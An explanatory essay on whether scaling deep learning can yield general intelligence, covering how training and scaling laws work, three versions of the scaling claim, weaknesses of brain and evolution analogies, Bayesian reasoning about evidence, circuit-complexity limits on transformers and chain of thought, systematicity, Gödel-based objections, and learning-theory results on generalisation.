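# Arguments, beyond analogy, about whether deep learning scales to general intelligence

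## The question, and what an argument about it must show

Deep learning, the method behind nearly all of today's leading artificial intelligence, trains many-layered neural networks by repeatedly adjusting their numerical weights to reduce a measured error. General intelligence is the ability to perform, or learn to perform, nearly all the cognitive tasks that people can. Whether larger versions of today's deep learning systems will reach general intelligence is "arguably the central disagreement" in AI forecasting, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND.

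Public debate about whether deep learning scales to general intelligence relies largely on comparisons with the human brain, evolution and the invention of the aeroplane. Other arguments start from what neural networks themselves can compute, what their training requires, how their performance changes with size, and where they fail.

### How developers make a deep learning system

A neural network is a long calculation that turns input numbers into output numbers through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by stored numbers, called weights, adds up the results and applies a simple function to each sum. The weights start out random, and training adjusts them. GPT-3, a language model OpenAI announced in 2020, had 175 billion weights.

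Training a language model begins with pretraining. Developers collect a very large body of text and cut it into tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each point in the text, the network assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training program scores these predictions with the loss, which is the average negative logarithm of the probabilities the network gave to the tokens that actually came next.

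Suppose the text runs "ice cream melts", one token per word, and the network gives the three tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 as their turns come. With logarithms to base 2, the penalties are 1, 2 and 3 bits:

loss = (1 + 2 + 3) / 3 = 2 bits per token

A network that gave each of four possible tokens a probability of 1/4 every time would get the same score. If the network had given "melts" a probability of 1/4 instead of 1/8, the loss would have been 5/3, or about 1.67 bits. A token adds nothing to the loss if the network gave it a probability of 1, but adds more as that probability approaches 0, so confident mistakes raise the loss a great deal.

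For every weight, the training program computes whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss, then moves the weight a little in the direction that lowers it. It repeats this procedure, called gradient descent, on more text an enormous number of times. *The Scaling Hypothesis*, by the essayist Gwern Branwen (2020), sketches what a network learns along the way, measuring the loss in bits per character. Blind guessing gives a loss of 8 bits. Learning which letters are common and how often spaces occur lowers it to about 5, and learning which words exist lowers it to 3 or 4. At around 2 bits, the network's sentences start to make sense.

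A pretrained model is trained to continue text, so developers add reinforcement learning to train it to answer questions and complete tasks. The model makes many attempts at a task, such as a programming problem, and a person, another model or an automatic test scores them. Training then makes the better-scored behaviour more likely. Developers also use reinforcement learning to improve the model's chain of thought, the intermediate text it writes and then reads while working towards an answer. After that, they usually freeze the weights and release the model. It can then use what is in the current conversation, but the conversation doesn't change its weights.

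All this takes compute, measured as the number of arithmetic operations used to train or run a model. GPT-3's training took about 3 × 10²³ of them. Sarma and colleagues report that the training compute of leading models has grown four- to sixfold a year since 2010. Loss has fallen regularly enough with that growth for researchers to fit formulas to it, called scaling laws. This regularity is the main reason anyone thinks scale might be enough for general intelligence.

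### What would count as general intelligence

The working definition covers cognitive tasks, so it excludes physical work such as plumbing. Its standard is people in general, so a system could meet it without equalling the best specialist in every field. Because the definition includes the words "or learn to perform", a system with gaps in its abilities still qualifies if it can fill them by learning, much as a new employee does.

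Other definitions move the line. OpenAI's charter speaks of "most economically valuable work". A stricter definition in the forecasting literature requires a system to match or exceed the best human professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks. A machine that could replace a competent accountant, translator or programmer, but not the leading ones, might be generally intelligent by the working definition and would fail the stricter one. Two people could then agree on every fact about it and still give opposite answers. (Psychologists and theorists have definitions of their own, some of them mathematical.)

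Forecasts depend heavily on the definition chosen. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues discuss, the median date for an even chance of "high-level machine intelligence" was 2047, while for "full automation of labor" it was 2116. Some of that 69-year gap reflects a real difference between the targets, and some comes from how the survey framed the questions.

The leading systems of December 2026, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, write and run code, use other software, and often finish programming tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. A year earlier, the evaluation group METR estimated that one leading model could succeed half the time on tasks that would take a person nearly five hours. By early 2026, Sarma and colleagues had described leading systems as competent in mathematics, medicine and general knowledge as well as in coding. Scores on Humanity's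 Last Exam, a set of expert-level academic questions, had risen from roughly 8 per cent for OpenAI's o1 to 37 per cent for Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Long research projects were harder for AI systems. In a 2024 comparison, AI agents could beat human experts at short research-engineering tasks, but the humans made better use of extra time.

### Three claims about scaling

The claim that deep learning "scales" to general intelligence can mean three things. The strong scaling claim is that scaling up the existing training recipe will produce general intelligence. The moderate scaling claim is that deep learning will reach it with additions of the size the field makes every year or two. The broad claim is only that some future form of deep learning will reach it, however much its design and training differ from today's.

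The strong claim implies the moderate and broad claims, but they don't imply the strong claim. Much confusion comes from treating an argument against the strong claim as an argument against all three, or an argument for the broad claim as an argument for the strong one.

There is no sharp boundary between an ordinary addition and a new paradigm, and a disagreement about the moderate claim can be a disagreement about where to draw it. In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, Scott Alexander (2026) asks how big the sceptics' "new paradigm" needs to be. His list of landmarks includes the transformer, the 2017 network design on which current language models rest; chatbots trained on human ratings, in 2022; and chain of thought, in 2024. The last two kept the network and its pretraining and added something on top, so they are fair examples of ordinary additions, while the transformer was a bigger step.

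According to Alexander, the AI researcher Yann LeCun thinks the first generally intelligent systems may come from deep learning, but not from language models. He would therefore reject the strong claim and probably the moderate one, but could accept the broad one. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus expects deep learning to need combining with something else, and whether he rejects the broad claim depends on how much of the hybrid is still a trained network. Labels in the literature don't always match the ones used here. Branwen's "strong scaling hypothesis" is close to the strong claim, but his "weak" one, that researchers must first find the right algorithms module by module and then enlarge them, is closer to the broad claim than to the moderate one.

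An objection about memory shows why the separation matters. In *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*, Steven Byrnes (2026) argues that a trained model with frozen weights cannot imitate a learner whose weights change over millions of steps, because the model has only its temporary internal activity to work with. The strong claim is false if he is right and two further premises hold: general intelligence requires continual learning (acquiring lasting knowledge and skills during use, without losing the old ones), and the existing recipe freezes the weights.

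But a commenter on Byrnes's essay proposed, roughly, that developers let a model work something out in conversation and then train it on the result, so that next time it knows the answer without the conversation. If this works, it is an ordinary addition, and the moderate claim still stands. Byrnes doubts that any such modification would amount to real continual learning. That is a separate argument, and it needs evidence beyond the fact that a model with frozen weights cannot imitate a learner.

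### Why analogies stall

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) sets out the form of an argument from analogy: two things are alike in certain known respects, and the first has some further feature, so the second has it too. But resemblances are easy to find, and they may not support the conclusion. The philosopher Peter Achinstein noticed that "has the same colour as", among swans, obeys the same logical rules as "is congruent with", among line segments. Swans of the same colour often gather in groups, but that is no reason to think congruent line segments do.

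The brain and an artificial neural network are both networks of simple units with adjustable connections, as is the nervous system of a roundworm, which is not generally intelligent. This shared property may be necessary for general intelligence, but the comparison gives no reason to think it is what makes the brain generally intelligent. The brain does establish that a physical system can be generally intelligent, which few people on either side deny.

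Comparing the number of operations used by brains and deep networks is less informative than one might hope. A common estimate is that the brain performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, or about 10²⁴ over thirty years (10⁹ seconds). GPT-3's training came within a factor of about three of that total in 2020, and GPT-3 was not generally intelligent. By 2025, a commenter on *Foom and Doom 1* estimated the price of 3 × 10²³ operations at roughly $200,000. In *Brain-inspired AGI and the "lifetime anchor"* (2021), Byrnes explained that such a match may show little because, if the brain runs a fundamentally different learning algorithm, there is no reason for its data and compute needs to resemble a deep network's. The match would matter only if the algorithms were alike, which cannot be determined by counting operations.

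The analogy with flight is even more awkward because it can support either side. Aeroplanes fly without flapping, so perhaps machines can think without copying the brain. Yet the Wright brothers studied soaring birds and designed a machine, whereas training is closer to an automated search over millions of random shapes.

The evolution analogy has had the most careful treatment. Evolution was a blind search with a crude objective, and it produced human intelligence. Gradient descent is also an automated search with a crude objective, so perhaps it will do the same. Byrnes (2021), in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, divided the analogy into three parts. First, engineers write an outer algorithm that searches for an inner one. Second, the search designs the inner algorithm, so the engineers cannot explain how it works. Third, the inner algorithm, once found,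 is intelligent on its own, just as a person can answer a question without any further evolution.

Byrnes thought it unlikely that all three would hold, and he offered a rival mapping. In his mapping, the genome corresponds to the program that engineers write, learning within a lifetime to training, and an adult to the trained model. Evolution's only counterpart is the engineers. Both mappings fit the biology, so they don't settle the dispute on their own.

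Byrnes also argued that the outer search would get too little information, because learning algorithms are slow to run. If each candidate must learn for weeks or months before anyone can evaluate it, the search gets few results, enough to tune some settings but hardly enough to design a learner from scratch. He also expected the learned algorithms to run slowly. A search confined to networks that mostly multiply matrices might find a way to sort lists by multiplying matrices, but it would be far slower than ordinary sorting code. Finally, he argued that engineers would have to solve the hardest problem twice, because the training program can already build new understanding and the trained model would have to learn to do so by other means.

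His readers set about checking these claims. One replied that designers can pick a network suited to their hardware, and estimated that most useful algorithms would be slowed by well under a factor of ten. Another pointed out that GPT-3 could already learn a task from a few examples in its input, an ability that training had produced without anyone designing it. Byrnes answered that GPT-3 could not keep expanding its knowledge this way, if only because it could take in a limited amount of text. He also called this case, in which training supplies both knowledge and the ability to extend it, probably the weakest point in that part of his argument. Later systems have weakened it further, because a model that works through a day's programming builds up a good deal of understanding along the way, even though its weights don't change.

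If Byrnes is right about evolution, the scaling claims lose one support, but the broad claim is otherwise unaffected. He doubted that successors of GPT-3 would reach general intelligence, but he regarded GPT-3 as "great evidence" that learning algorithms which people write and understand can acquire a common-sense picture of the world. Quintin Pope's *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* (2023) attacked a different inference from the evolution analogy, that AI abilities will leap ahead as suddenly as human ones did. Pope too argued from mechanism, saying that the human leap happened for reasons specific to evolution.

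A comparison becomes a claim about mechanism when it states how the shared property is connected to the result and gives reasons to expect the same connection in the new case. The philosopher Paul Bartha requires both of a good analogical argument, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. In *Analogy*, Gentner (2025) credits the philosopher Mary Hesse with the related point that fruitful scientific analogies rest on causal relations. For evolution, the claim might be that a search finds a generally intelligent algorithm whenever the space it searches contains one, the objective rewards steps towards it, and the trials yield enough information. We can then ask whether gradient descent meets each condition, without relying on the comparison with evolution.

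An analogy can suggest an experiment even when its mechanism is unknown. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with laboratory electricity, including its colour, crooked path and sulphurous smell. Pointed metal also attracted laboratory electricity. Franklin could not explain why sharing the twelve properties should mean that lightning shared this one too, so he sensibly called for a test ("Let the experiment be made").

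### How evidence bears on the question

An experimental result helps decide between two views only if it is more likely under one than the other. Suppose, using invented numbers, that someone gives the moderate claim a 50 per cent chance, then sees a result that had a 60 per cent chance of appearing if the claim is true and a 20 per cent chance if it is false. In a hundred such cases, the claim would be true in fifty, and thirty of those would show the result. It would be false in the other fifty, and ten of those would show it. The claim is therefore true in thirty of the forty cases that show the result, so the person's confidence in it should rise from 50 to 75 per cent.

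Only the ratio matters, here three to one. The general rule is

odds after the evidence = odds before × (chance of the evidence if the claim is true / chance if it is false)

Someone who began at 10 per cent, or odds of 1 to 9, should move to odds of 3 to 9, which is 25 per cent. The two people remain far apart after seeing the same evidence, and neither is being unreasonable. If the result were 60 per cent likely whether or not the claim was true, the likelihood ratio would be one and nobody should change their estimate, however impressive the result.

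Much of the evidence cited in this debate has a likelihood ratio near one. Sarma and colleagues observe that both camps expect benchmark scores to keep rising, so further rises do little to show which camp is right. Sarma and colleagues would instead look at whether models that cost $10 billion or more to train succeed on tasks unlike any they were trained on. The ratio also depends on which claim is being tested. If ever larger models with frozen weights keep failing to retain what they learned last week, that counts heavily against the strong claim but hardly at all against the moderate one, which allows for an addition that nobody has yet made to those models.

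Two pieces of evidence count in full only if they are independent. Two independent results, each three times likelier if a claim is true, raise even odds to 9 to 1, or 90 per cent. But two tests of the same skill may be little more than one result reported twice, in which case the probability stays close to the 75 per cent that one result would give. Human intelligence evolved whether or not gradient descent can produce anything like it, so the fact that it evolved has a likelihood ratio of about one until somebody shows that evolution and gradient descent work alike in the relevant ways.

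## What neural networks can represent and compute

If no setting of a network's weights could carry out the computations that general intelligence requires, training could not produce it, and all three scaling claims would be false. Some arguments that no such setting exists are mathematical, and others are based on the nature of thought. Defenders of deep learning often reply with the universal approximation theorem, which covers less than its name suggests.

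### The universal approximation theorem

Take a network with one layer of N units between its input and its output. For a list x of d input numbers, the output is

g(x) = a₁σ(w₁·x + b₁) + … + a_N σ(w_N·x + b_N)

Each wᵢ is a list of d weights, aᵢ and bᵢ are single numbers, and σ is the simple function that the network applies to each sum. George Cybenko proved a version of the theorem in 1989 for S-shaped choices of σ, and Moshe Leshno and colleagues proved a more general one in 1993. Let σ be any continuous function that is not a polynomial. Then for every continuous function f on a closed and bounded region K of d-dimensional space, and every margin of error ε > 0, there are an N and a choice of weights for which

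|f(x) − g(x)| < ε for every x in K

The case of a single input shows why. A steep S-shaped unit makes a step, subtracting a later step from an earlier one makes a bump, and enough narrow bumps of the right heights can approximate any continuous curve.

The theorem puts no limit on N, which can be enormous. A network whose weights fill B bits of memory can represent at most 2^B different functions. There are 2^(2ⁿ) yes-or-no functions of n bits, so a network design that can represent all of them needs at least 2ⁿ bits of weights. GPT-3's 175 billion weights, at 16 bits each, come to 2.8 trillion bits, which is less than 2⁴². Its design therefore cannot represent every yes-or-no function of 42 bits, and a short sentence of ordinary text takes several hundred bits. Most of these functions have no pattern at all, so the count doesn't rule out general intelligence. But the theorem gives no reason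 to think that a network anyone could build would achieve it.

The theorem also doesn't show how to find the weights. Joar Skalse's *Some Arguments Against Strong Scaling*, an essay written soon after ChatGPT's release, points out that cruder methods have much the same guarantee. Given enough text and memory, a program that stored all its training text in a table and looked up the most common continuation would predict text as well as anything could, but nobody expects to build general intelligence that way.

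### Shallow circuits and the swapping problem

The theorem also fixes the number of inputs, whereas a language model handles texts of many lengths with the same weights. These models use a design called the transformer, which is made of layers. In each layer, a step called attention gives every token position a weighted average of numbers from other positions, and a small network then processes the result. This happens at all positions simultaneously, which is why transformers train quickly on parallel hardware. But the number of layers is the same for ten tokens as for ten thousand, so a model that answers immediately has a fixed number of consecutive steps.

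Computer scientists study this kind of computation with circuits, which are networks of simple gates that take in and put out zeros and ones. A circuit's size is its number of gates, and its depth is the longest path from input to output. *Saturated Transformers are Constant-Depth Threshold Circuits* (2021) compares depth to running time on an ideal parallel computer. Four classes of problem matter here, where n is the length of the input and "polynomial" means growing no faster than some fixed power of n:

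- AC⁰: problems that circuits of constant depth and polynomial size can solve with AND, OR and NOT gates, where a gate may take any number of inputs.
- TC⁰: the same, with the addition of majority gates, which output 1 when more than half of their inputs are 1. These gates let a circuit count.
- NC¹: problems that polynomial-size circuits can solve with two-input AND and OR gates (and NOT gates) when the depth may grow in proportion to the logarithm of n.
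- P: problems that an ordinary computer can solve in a polynomial number of steps.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved that a transformer that answers without intermediate steps can solve only problems in TC⁰. They assumed a fixed number of layers and internal numbers with about log n bits each, enough to store a position in an input of length n. If the number of bits is fixed too, the transformer can solve only problems in AC⁰, a smaller class contained in TC⁰, according to a survey by Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*. Both results concern exact answers on inputs of every length, so a transformer may still solve a harder problem when the input is short.

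Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024), in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, give an example of a problem that probably lies outside TC⁰. Balls A to E start in places 1 to 5, and the instructions are to swap places 1 and 3, then 3 and 5, then 4 and 2:

ABCDE → CBADE → CBEDA → CDEBA

Ball A ends in place 5. Reversing the order of the first two swaps would put it in place 3 instead, so counting how often each swap occurs is not enough to find its final place. A light switch is easier, because its final position depends only on whether the number of flips is odd or even, which a TC⁰ circuit can compute.

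TC⁰ circuits can track rearrangements of four balls. David Barrington proved in the 1980s that every problem in NC¹ can be converted into one of tracking rearrangements of five balls. If a TC⁰ circuit could solve the five-ball problem, TC⁰ circuits could therefore solve every problem in NC¹, and the two classes would be the same. Merrill and colleagues found that several more familiar tasks contain the five-ball problem, such as running a computer program, keeping track of who holds what in a long story, and following a chess game from the start and end squares of each move.

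Most complexity theorists believe that TC⁰ is smaller than NC¹, but nobody had proved it by mid-2026, when *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs* (2026) described strong limits on TC⁰ circuits as a central open problem. Aaronson (2026) reported in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* that Anthropic and OpenAI released proofs in November 2026 of Valiant's conjecture, which is about circuits that add and multiply. That result doesn't settle whether TC⁰ is smaller than NC¹, so the limit on tracking swaps still depends on that assumption.

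How much the limit matters depends on the length of the input. Eight swaps can be combined in neighbouring pairs into four rearrangements, then two, then one, which takes three rounds. A thousand swaps take ten. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, showed how to build transformers that work in this way, and proved that d layers are enough for any sequence of length up to

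2^((d − 9)/4) + 1

This comes to about 55 steps for 32 layers and about 220,000 for 80. They also tested this by training transformers to track five objects. Doubling the number of steps a model could track took about five more layers, while doubling its width added only about seven steps. Enlarging a model therefore helps little with this kind of problem unless the model gets deeper.

Merrill and Sabharwal argued that any design as parallel as the transformer will probably have similar limits. They saw this as a possible weakness of scaling in general, because developers need parallel computation to train very large models. Merrill and colleagues proved that the best-known state-space models are also limited to TC⁰, even though this rival design appears to process text one step at a time.

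### What writing intermediate steps adds

The TC⁰ result does not apply to a model that reads its own output. Such a model can write down the arrangement of the balls after every swap. Each new arrangement depends only on the previous one and the next swap, so a shallow network can produce it. For ten thousand swaps, the network runs ten thousand times. Its weights and layers stay the same, but the number of consecutive steps grows with the number of swaps.

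The gain depends on how much the model writes. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) worked out much of what is in the table below, and Kolaitis and Sengupta list later additions. The last row comes from *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*.

| Intermediate tokens written | Layers | Bits per internal number | What the transformer can compute |
|---|---|---|---|
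| None | Fixed | Fixed | Only AC⁰ problems |
| None | Fixed | About log n | Only TC⁰ problems |
| About log n | Fixed | About log n | Still only TC⁰ problems |
| In proportion to n | Fixed | About log n | The swapping problem, among others, but nothing that needs much more than n² time |
| Polynomial in n | Fixed | About log n | Exactly the problems in P |
| No limit | Fixed | About log n | Anything a computer with unlimited memory can |
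| None | About log n | About log n | The swapping problem, among others |

*Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) explains that log n written tokens add nothing because there are so few possible texts of that length that a circuit can check them all at once. With an alphabet of two symbols and an input of length 1,024, a chain of ten symbols has only 1,024 possible forms. The circuit tests them all in parallel and accepts the input if any valid chain leads to acceptance. A chain of a thousand symbols would have 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible forms, far too many to check this way.

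Some of the positive results assume idealised details, such as attention that falls equally on the best-matching positions and ignores all others. They also show only that suitable weights exist. Still, they remove the main mathematical objection to the scaling claims. Chain of thought is already part of the recipe, so the limits on what a network can compute without written working count only against a version of the strong claim that relies on pretraining alone and forbids such working. The remaining issue is the amount of computation, because each written token requires another run of the network.

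Experiments on small models agree closely with the theory. He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, trained four-layer transformers on a tracking problem with 60 possible answers. Models that wrote out every intermediate result were always right at every length tested, up to 128. When the researchers replaced the written steps with filler, accuracy fell to between 1.5 and 1.9 per cent, about the 1.7 per cent expected from guessing. Models trained without written steps kept track for about 8 steps with two layers, 30 with four and 110 with eight. Models that wrote down only every second result, or fewer, did no better than guessing.

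In the same study, models did worse than the theory allows on another problem with 60 answers. A shallow circuit exists that always solves it, but models without written steps reached only 25 per cent accuracy at length 128 because training didn't find that circuit.

Large models show the same gap between what they could represent and what they do. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) introduced StateBench, a test with four levels of difficulty. At the easiest level, variables never change once set. At the second, they can be given new values. At the third, a variable's new value can depend on its old one, as when a program adds 5 to x. At the hardest, variables swap values. Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5 and two GPT-6 models did well on the two easier levels, but their performance on the two harder ones fell to chance as the inputs grew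 to between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens.

TC⁰ can't be the whole explanation, because an idealised transformer can solve the third level without writing anything. Olmo Hybrid, an openly released model with 7 billion weights, is even clearer evidence. It combines attention with layers that carry a running state from each token to the next, and those layers can in theory track any number of swaps. Yet StateBench found that after ordinary pretraining the model performed at chance on swaps at every length. Smaller networks with such layers learned the task when researchers trained them on it directly, and some then handled sequences about ten times longer than those in training. The leading models can also avoid tracking the swaps themselves by writing and running a ten-line program that performs them.

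### The argument from systematicity

Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn made a different kind of argument in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), long before transformers. It starts from what thinking is like:

1. Thought is productive. People can think an unlimited number of thoughts, including ones that neither they nor their ancestors ever had before.
2. Thought is systematic. Anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John.
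3. The best explanation is that thoughts have parts, that the same parts can go together in different arrangements, and that the meaning of the whole depends on the parts and their arrangement. Thinking must also respond to that structure.
4. Neural networks have units that excite and inhibit one another, but no representations with this kind of structure.
5. So neural networks do not explain thought, unless they merely implement a system of structured symbols.

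Skalse turns this into an argument about AI. A person can understand that Alexander the Great never visited a McDonald's, and anyone who can picture a blue block on a red one can also picture a red block on a blue one. A machine with human-level intelligence would need these abilities too. If the abilities require structured symbols and networks do not use such symbols, networks should hit a limit. Skalse found the argument persuasive but thought its conclusion suspiciously strong.

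The fourth premise is the weak point, because discrete structure can be built from continuous parts. A commenter on Skalse's essay observed that digital computers, for example, run on electrical currents. A network could represent blue as (1, 0) and red as (0, 1), and use the first two of four numbers for the upper block and the last two for the lower one. Blue on red would then be (1, 0, 0, 1), and red on blue would be (0, 1, 1, 0). Both contain the same parts in different arrangements, and a later layer can pick out the upper block whatever its colour. Paul Smolensky developed a general scheme of this sort in 1990.

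Fodor and Pylyshyn had already answered that such a network only implements a symbol system. This is a serious reply if the question is how to explain the human mind. But it doesn't support scepticism about scaling, because a network that implements a generally intelligent symbol system is itself generally intelligent.

In a related argument, Skalse contrasts programs with circuits. A program can contain an instruction such as "copy x", which works for any x, while a circuit must handle each input wire separately. Suppose a simple network learns to copy binary numbers from training data that contains only odd numbers. The last digit is always 1, so the network can get a perfect score by always outputting 1 there. Given 110 (6), it may well return 111 (7).

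Attention weakens the claim that neural networks are circuits and intelligence needs programs, because it applies the same operation at every position and can copy whatever it finds there. Chain of thought in principle refutes the claim, because a transformer that writes enough intermediate steps can run any program that finishes in polynomial time.

Skalse accepted that networks could represent structured symbols but asked whether training would ever produce them. For example, a fully connected network can represent everything that a convolutional network (which applies the same small filter across an image) can, but in practice the two learn different things. One commenter objected that the same reasoning would prove that people are not intelligent, since the firing of neurons in a brain doesn't look like symbols either. Skalse replied that the brain might have structured representations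 built in, and that it probably doesn't learn by gradient descent. That reply is fair, but it makes the argument from systematicity depend on evidence about learning.

### Tests of composition

Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni supplied some of that evidence in 2018 with SCAN, a set of about 20,000 commands, such as "jump twice", that a network must translate into sequences of actions. The recurrent networks of the time got more than 99 per cent right when the test commands were a random sample. But when "jump" appeared in training only on its own, while "walk" and other verbs appeared in many combinations, the networks got about 1 per cent of the new "jump" commands right. A child who has learned to "walk twice" and then learns what "jump" means can also "jump twice". The networks got only around 20 per cent right on commands that called for longer action sequences than any in training.

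In 2023, Lake and Baroni changed the training method but kept a fairly standard network, a small transformer. They trained it on a long series of tasks, each with new rules for combining words, so it had to work out what new words meant from a few examples and reuse them. On a test with an invented language, it did about as well as 25 human participants, who were right about 80 per cent of the time, and it made similar mistakes. Its error rate on the "jump" test was under 1 per cent, but it still failed on action sequences longer than those it had trained on.

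Language models had already managed the longer sequences by then. In 2022, Denny Zhou and colleagues showed that an OpenAI model could solve at least 99 per cent of SCAN's long commands if the prompt contained 14 worked examples that broke a command into pieces and solved them in order. With ordinary chain-of-thought prompts, it solved 16 per cent. The examples showed the model how to divide the problem, and SCAN had been public for four years, so this isn't a pure test of systematicity. It does show that the model's weights already held the necessary operations and that the model could combine them by writing out the right steps.

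Newer models are still not fully systematic. StateBench presented problems with identical structure in six formats. On the easiest level, small pretrained models scored near the maximum when a problem looked like one from an existing long-text test, and near chance when it described changes to named spreadsheet cells. Even models with 7 billion weights did better on long sequences in the familiar format. A system that handled structure separately from content would do equally well in either format. But we would expect performance to vary with format and improve with size and training if models had partly learned the structure, a possibility that Fodor and Pylyshyn's fourth premise excludes.

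### Gödel's theorem

A last argument, if sound, would rule out general intelligence in any computer program, including a neural network. In 1931 Kurt Gödel proved that for any consistent formal system that includes basic arithmetic, and whose axioms a machine could list, there is a true statement of arithmetic that the system cannot prove. The philosopher John Lucas, in 1961, and later the physicist Roger Penrose argued that no such system can match a human mathematician. If a system could prove everything she could, they reasoned, she could still see that the statement it cannot prove is true.

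But the mathematician can prove only that G is true *if F is consistent*, and F can prove that too. To conclude that G is true, she would have to know that F is consistent. Since F is supposed to describe all her mathematical reasoning, she would have to recognise it as a description of herself and know that her reasoning could never lead to a contradiction. Real mathematicians are in no position to know this. Gottlob Frege, for example, spent years building a foundation for arithmetic, and in 1902 Bertrand Russell wrote to tell him that it contained a contradiction.

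The argument also assumes that the machine produces only the theorems of one consistent system. A language model makes mistakes, changes its answers and backs conjectures it can't prove, much as people do. Alan Turing pointed out in 1947 that theorems about the limits of such systems don't limit the intelligence of a machine that isn't assumed to be infallible.

Even if Lucas and Penrose were right, the gap they describe might have little practical importance. In November 2026, as Aaronson reported, AI proved theorems that mathematicians had sought for decades. One was the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which implies the Riemann hypothesis, a problem that had been open for more than 160 years. These proofs do not refute Lucas and Penrose, because they need only ordinary mathematical axioms, but they show that a machine can prove such theorems even if it can never prove its own Gödel sentence.

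## What can be learned from data

A suitable setting of the weights is useful only if training can find it. Training relies on a limited number of examples, and many settings that fit those examples equally well can produce different outputs on new inputs. Learning theory studies when a learner can expect to choose a setting that works on new inputs too, and how much computation this takes.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

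Two binary inputs have four possible combinations, and there are 2⁴ = 16 ways to label the four with 0s and 1s. Suppose a learner sees that 00 has the label 0 and that 01 and 10 have the label 1, and must guess the label of 11. Two of the 16 labellings fit what it has seen:

| Rule | 00 | 01 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Or": at least one input is 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| "Exclusive or": exactly one input is 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

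A guess of 1 is right if the rule is "or" and wrong if it is "exclusive or". The three training cases can be labelled in eight ways, and each leaves two possible labels for the fourth case. Over all 16 labellings of the four cases, every learner therefore guesses the fourth label correctly exactly eight times, whether it looks for patterns or always guesses 0.

Cullen Schaffer in 1994 and David Wolpert in 1996 proved that if every yes-or-no labelling of the inputs counts equally, every learner gets an average of 50 per cent right on the cases it hasn't seen. A related theorem is that every learner does badly on some problem that another learner solves perfectly. These theorems cover every possible learner, including human beings. If they showed, as people often think, that no general learner can exist and each kind of problem needs a learner designed for it, they would also rule out humans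 as general learners.

*The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) explains why this doesn't follow. The Kolmogorov complexity of a piece of data is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. A short program can print a million alternating 0s and 1s, but almost certainly no program much shorter than the list itself can print the results of a million coin flips. Fewer than one in 500 sequences of a given length can be printed by a program at least ten bits shorter than the sequence. An average over all labellings is therefore almost entirely an average over noise.

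Goldblum and colleagues proved a version of the theorem that limits how well a classifier can do on random yes-or-no labels. If its shortest description is K bits long, it can almost never beat guessing on n labels by more than about K/n bits per label. For a million-bit description and 100 million labels, the limit is 0.01 bits per label, which the classifier could reach by storing a million of the answers.

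The researchers used trained networks to compress the labels of real datasets, and counted the size of the network as part of the compressed file. For most datasets, the total was still far smaller than a plain list of the labels, which would be practically impossible if the labels were random. They also took tables of data on subjects such as flight delays and ad clicks, and turned each row into an image with one pixel per column. Convolutional networks, which engineers designed for photographs, learned to classify these images well even though the arrangement of the pixels meant nothing. Quite different problems evidently share enough structure for one learner's inductive bias to suit many of them.

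So the theorem is not an objection to general learners in the actual world. That doesn't settle whether one bias suits everything people can learn, since researchers tend to collect datasets in which they expect to find a pattern. A pattern can also have a short description and still be hard to find. A good encryption program is short, but its output looks like noise without the key, and no practical learner could predict it.

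### Why large networks don't just memorise

In 2016 Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues trained convolutional networks on photographs with random labels, which the networks fitted perfectly. Networks of the same kind, trained on the true labels, recognised new photographs well. Since these networks were large enough to memorise their training data, something other than limited capacity made them generalise.

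Older statistical theories are based on the variety of patterns a model could fit, so they give no useful guarantee for a network that can fit anything. The survey *Deep learning* (2021) described such results as appearing to contradict accepted statistical wisdom. It suggested that training algorithms favour some perfectly fitting models over others.

Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, replies that decades-old theory already covers these results, and that even a polynomial can reproduce them. Take a polynomial with many powers of x, and make the model pay for its coefficients as well as for its errors:

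penalty = γw₁² + γ²w₂² + γ³w₃² + …

Here wⱼ is the coefficient of xʲ and γ is greater than 1, so higher powers are penalized more. The line y = x and the curve y = x³ both pass through (−1, −1), (0, 0) and (1, 1), but at x = 2 they give 2 and 8. With γ = 10, the penalty is 10 for the line and 1,000 for the curve, and the perfect fit to the three points with the smallest penalty is almost exactly the line. If the data also include a point at (2, 8), the line no longer fits and the model has to use higher powers.

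Wilson fitted a 150th-order polynomial of this kind to several datasets. It gave sensible curves where the data had a pattern, and it could still fit pure noise perfectly. He calls such a preference a soft inductive bias, because it favours simple solutions without ruling out complex ones.

The theory that Wilson has in mind limits the error on new cases. If a network compresses to K bits and its n training examples are independent, then, apart from a small correction for the coding, the following holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

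error on new cases ≤ error on training cases + √((K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

With a million examples and δ = 0.01, a network that compresses to 100,000 bits can do at most about 19 percentage points worse on new cases than in training, and one that compresses to 10,000 bits at most about 6 points worse. The number of weights doesn't appear in the formula. In 2022, Sanae Lotfi and colleagues used a bound of this type on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. For a network with millions of weights, they obtained a limit of 16.6 per cent on the error, compared with 90 per cent for guessing. The bound correctly guarantees nothing for a network that has memorised random labels, because the network has to store the labels and so compresses badly.

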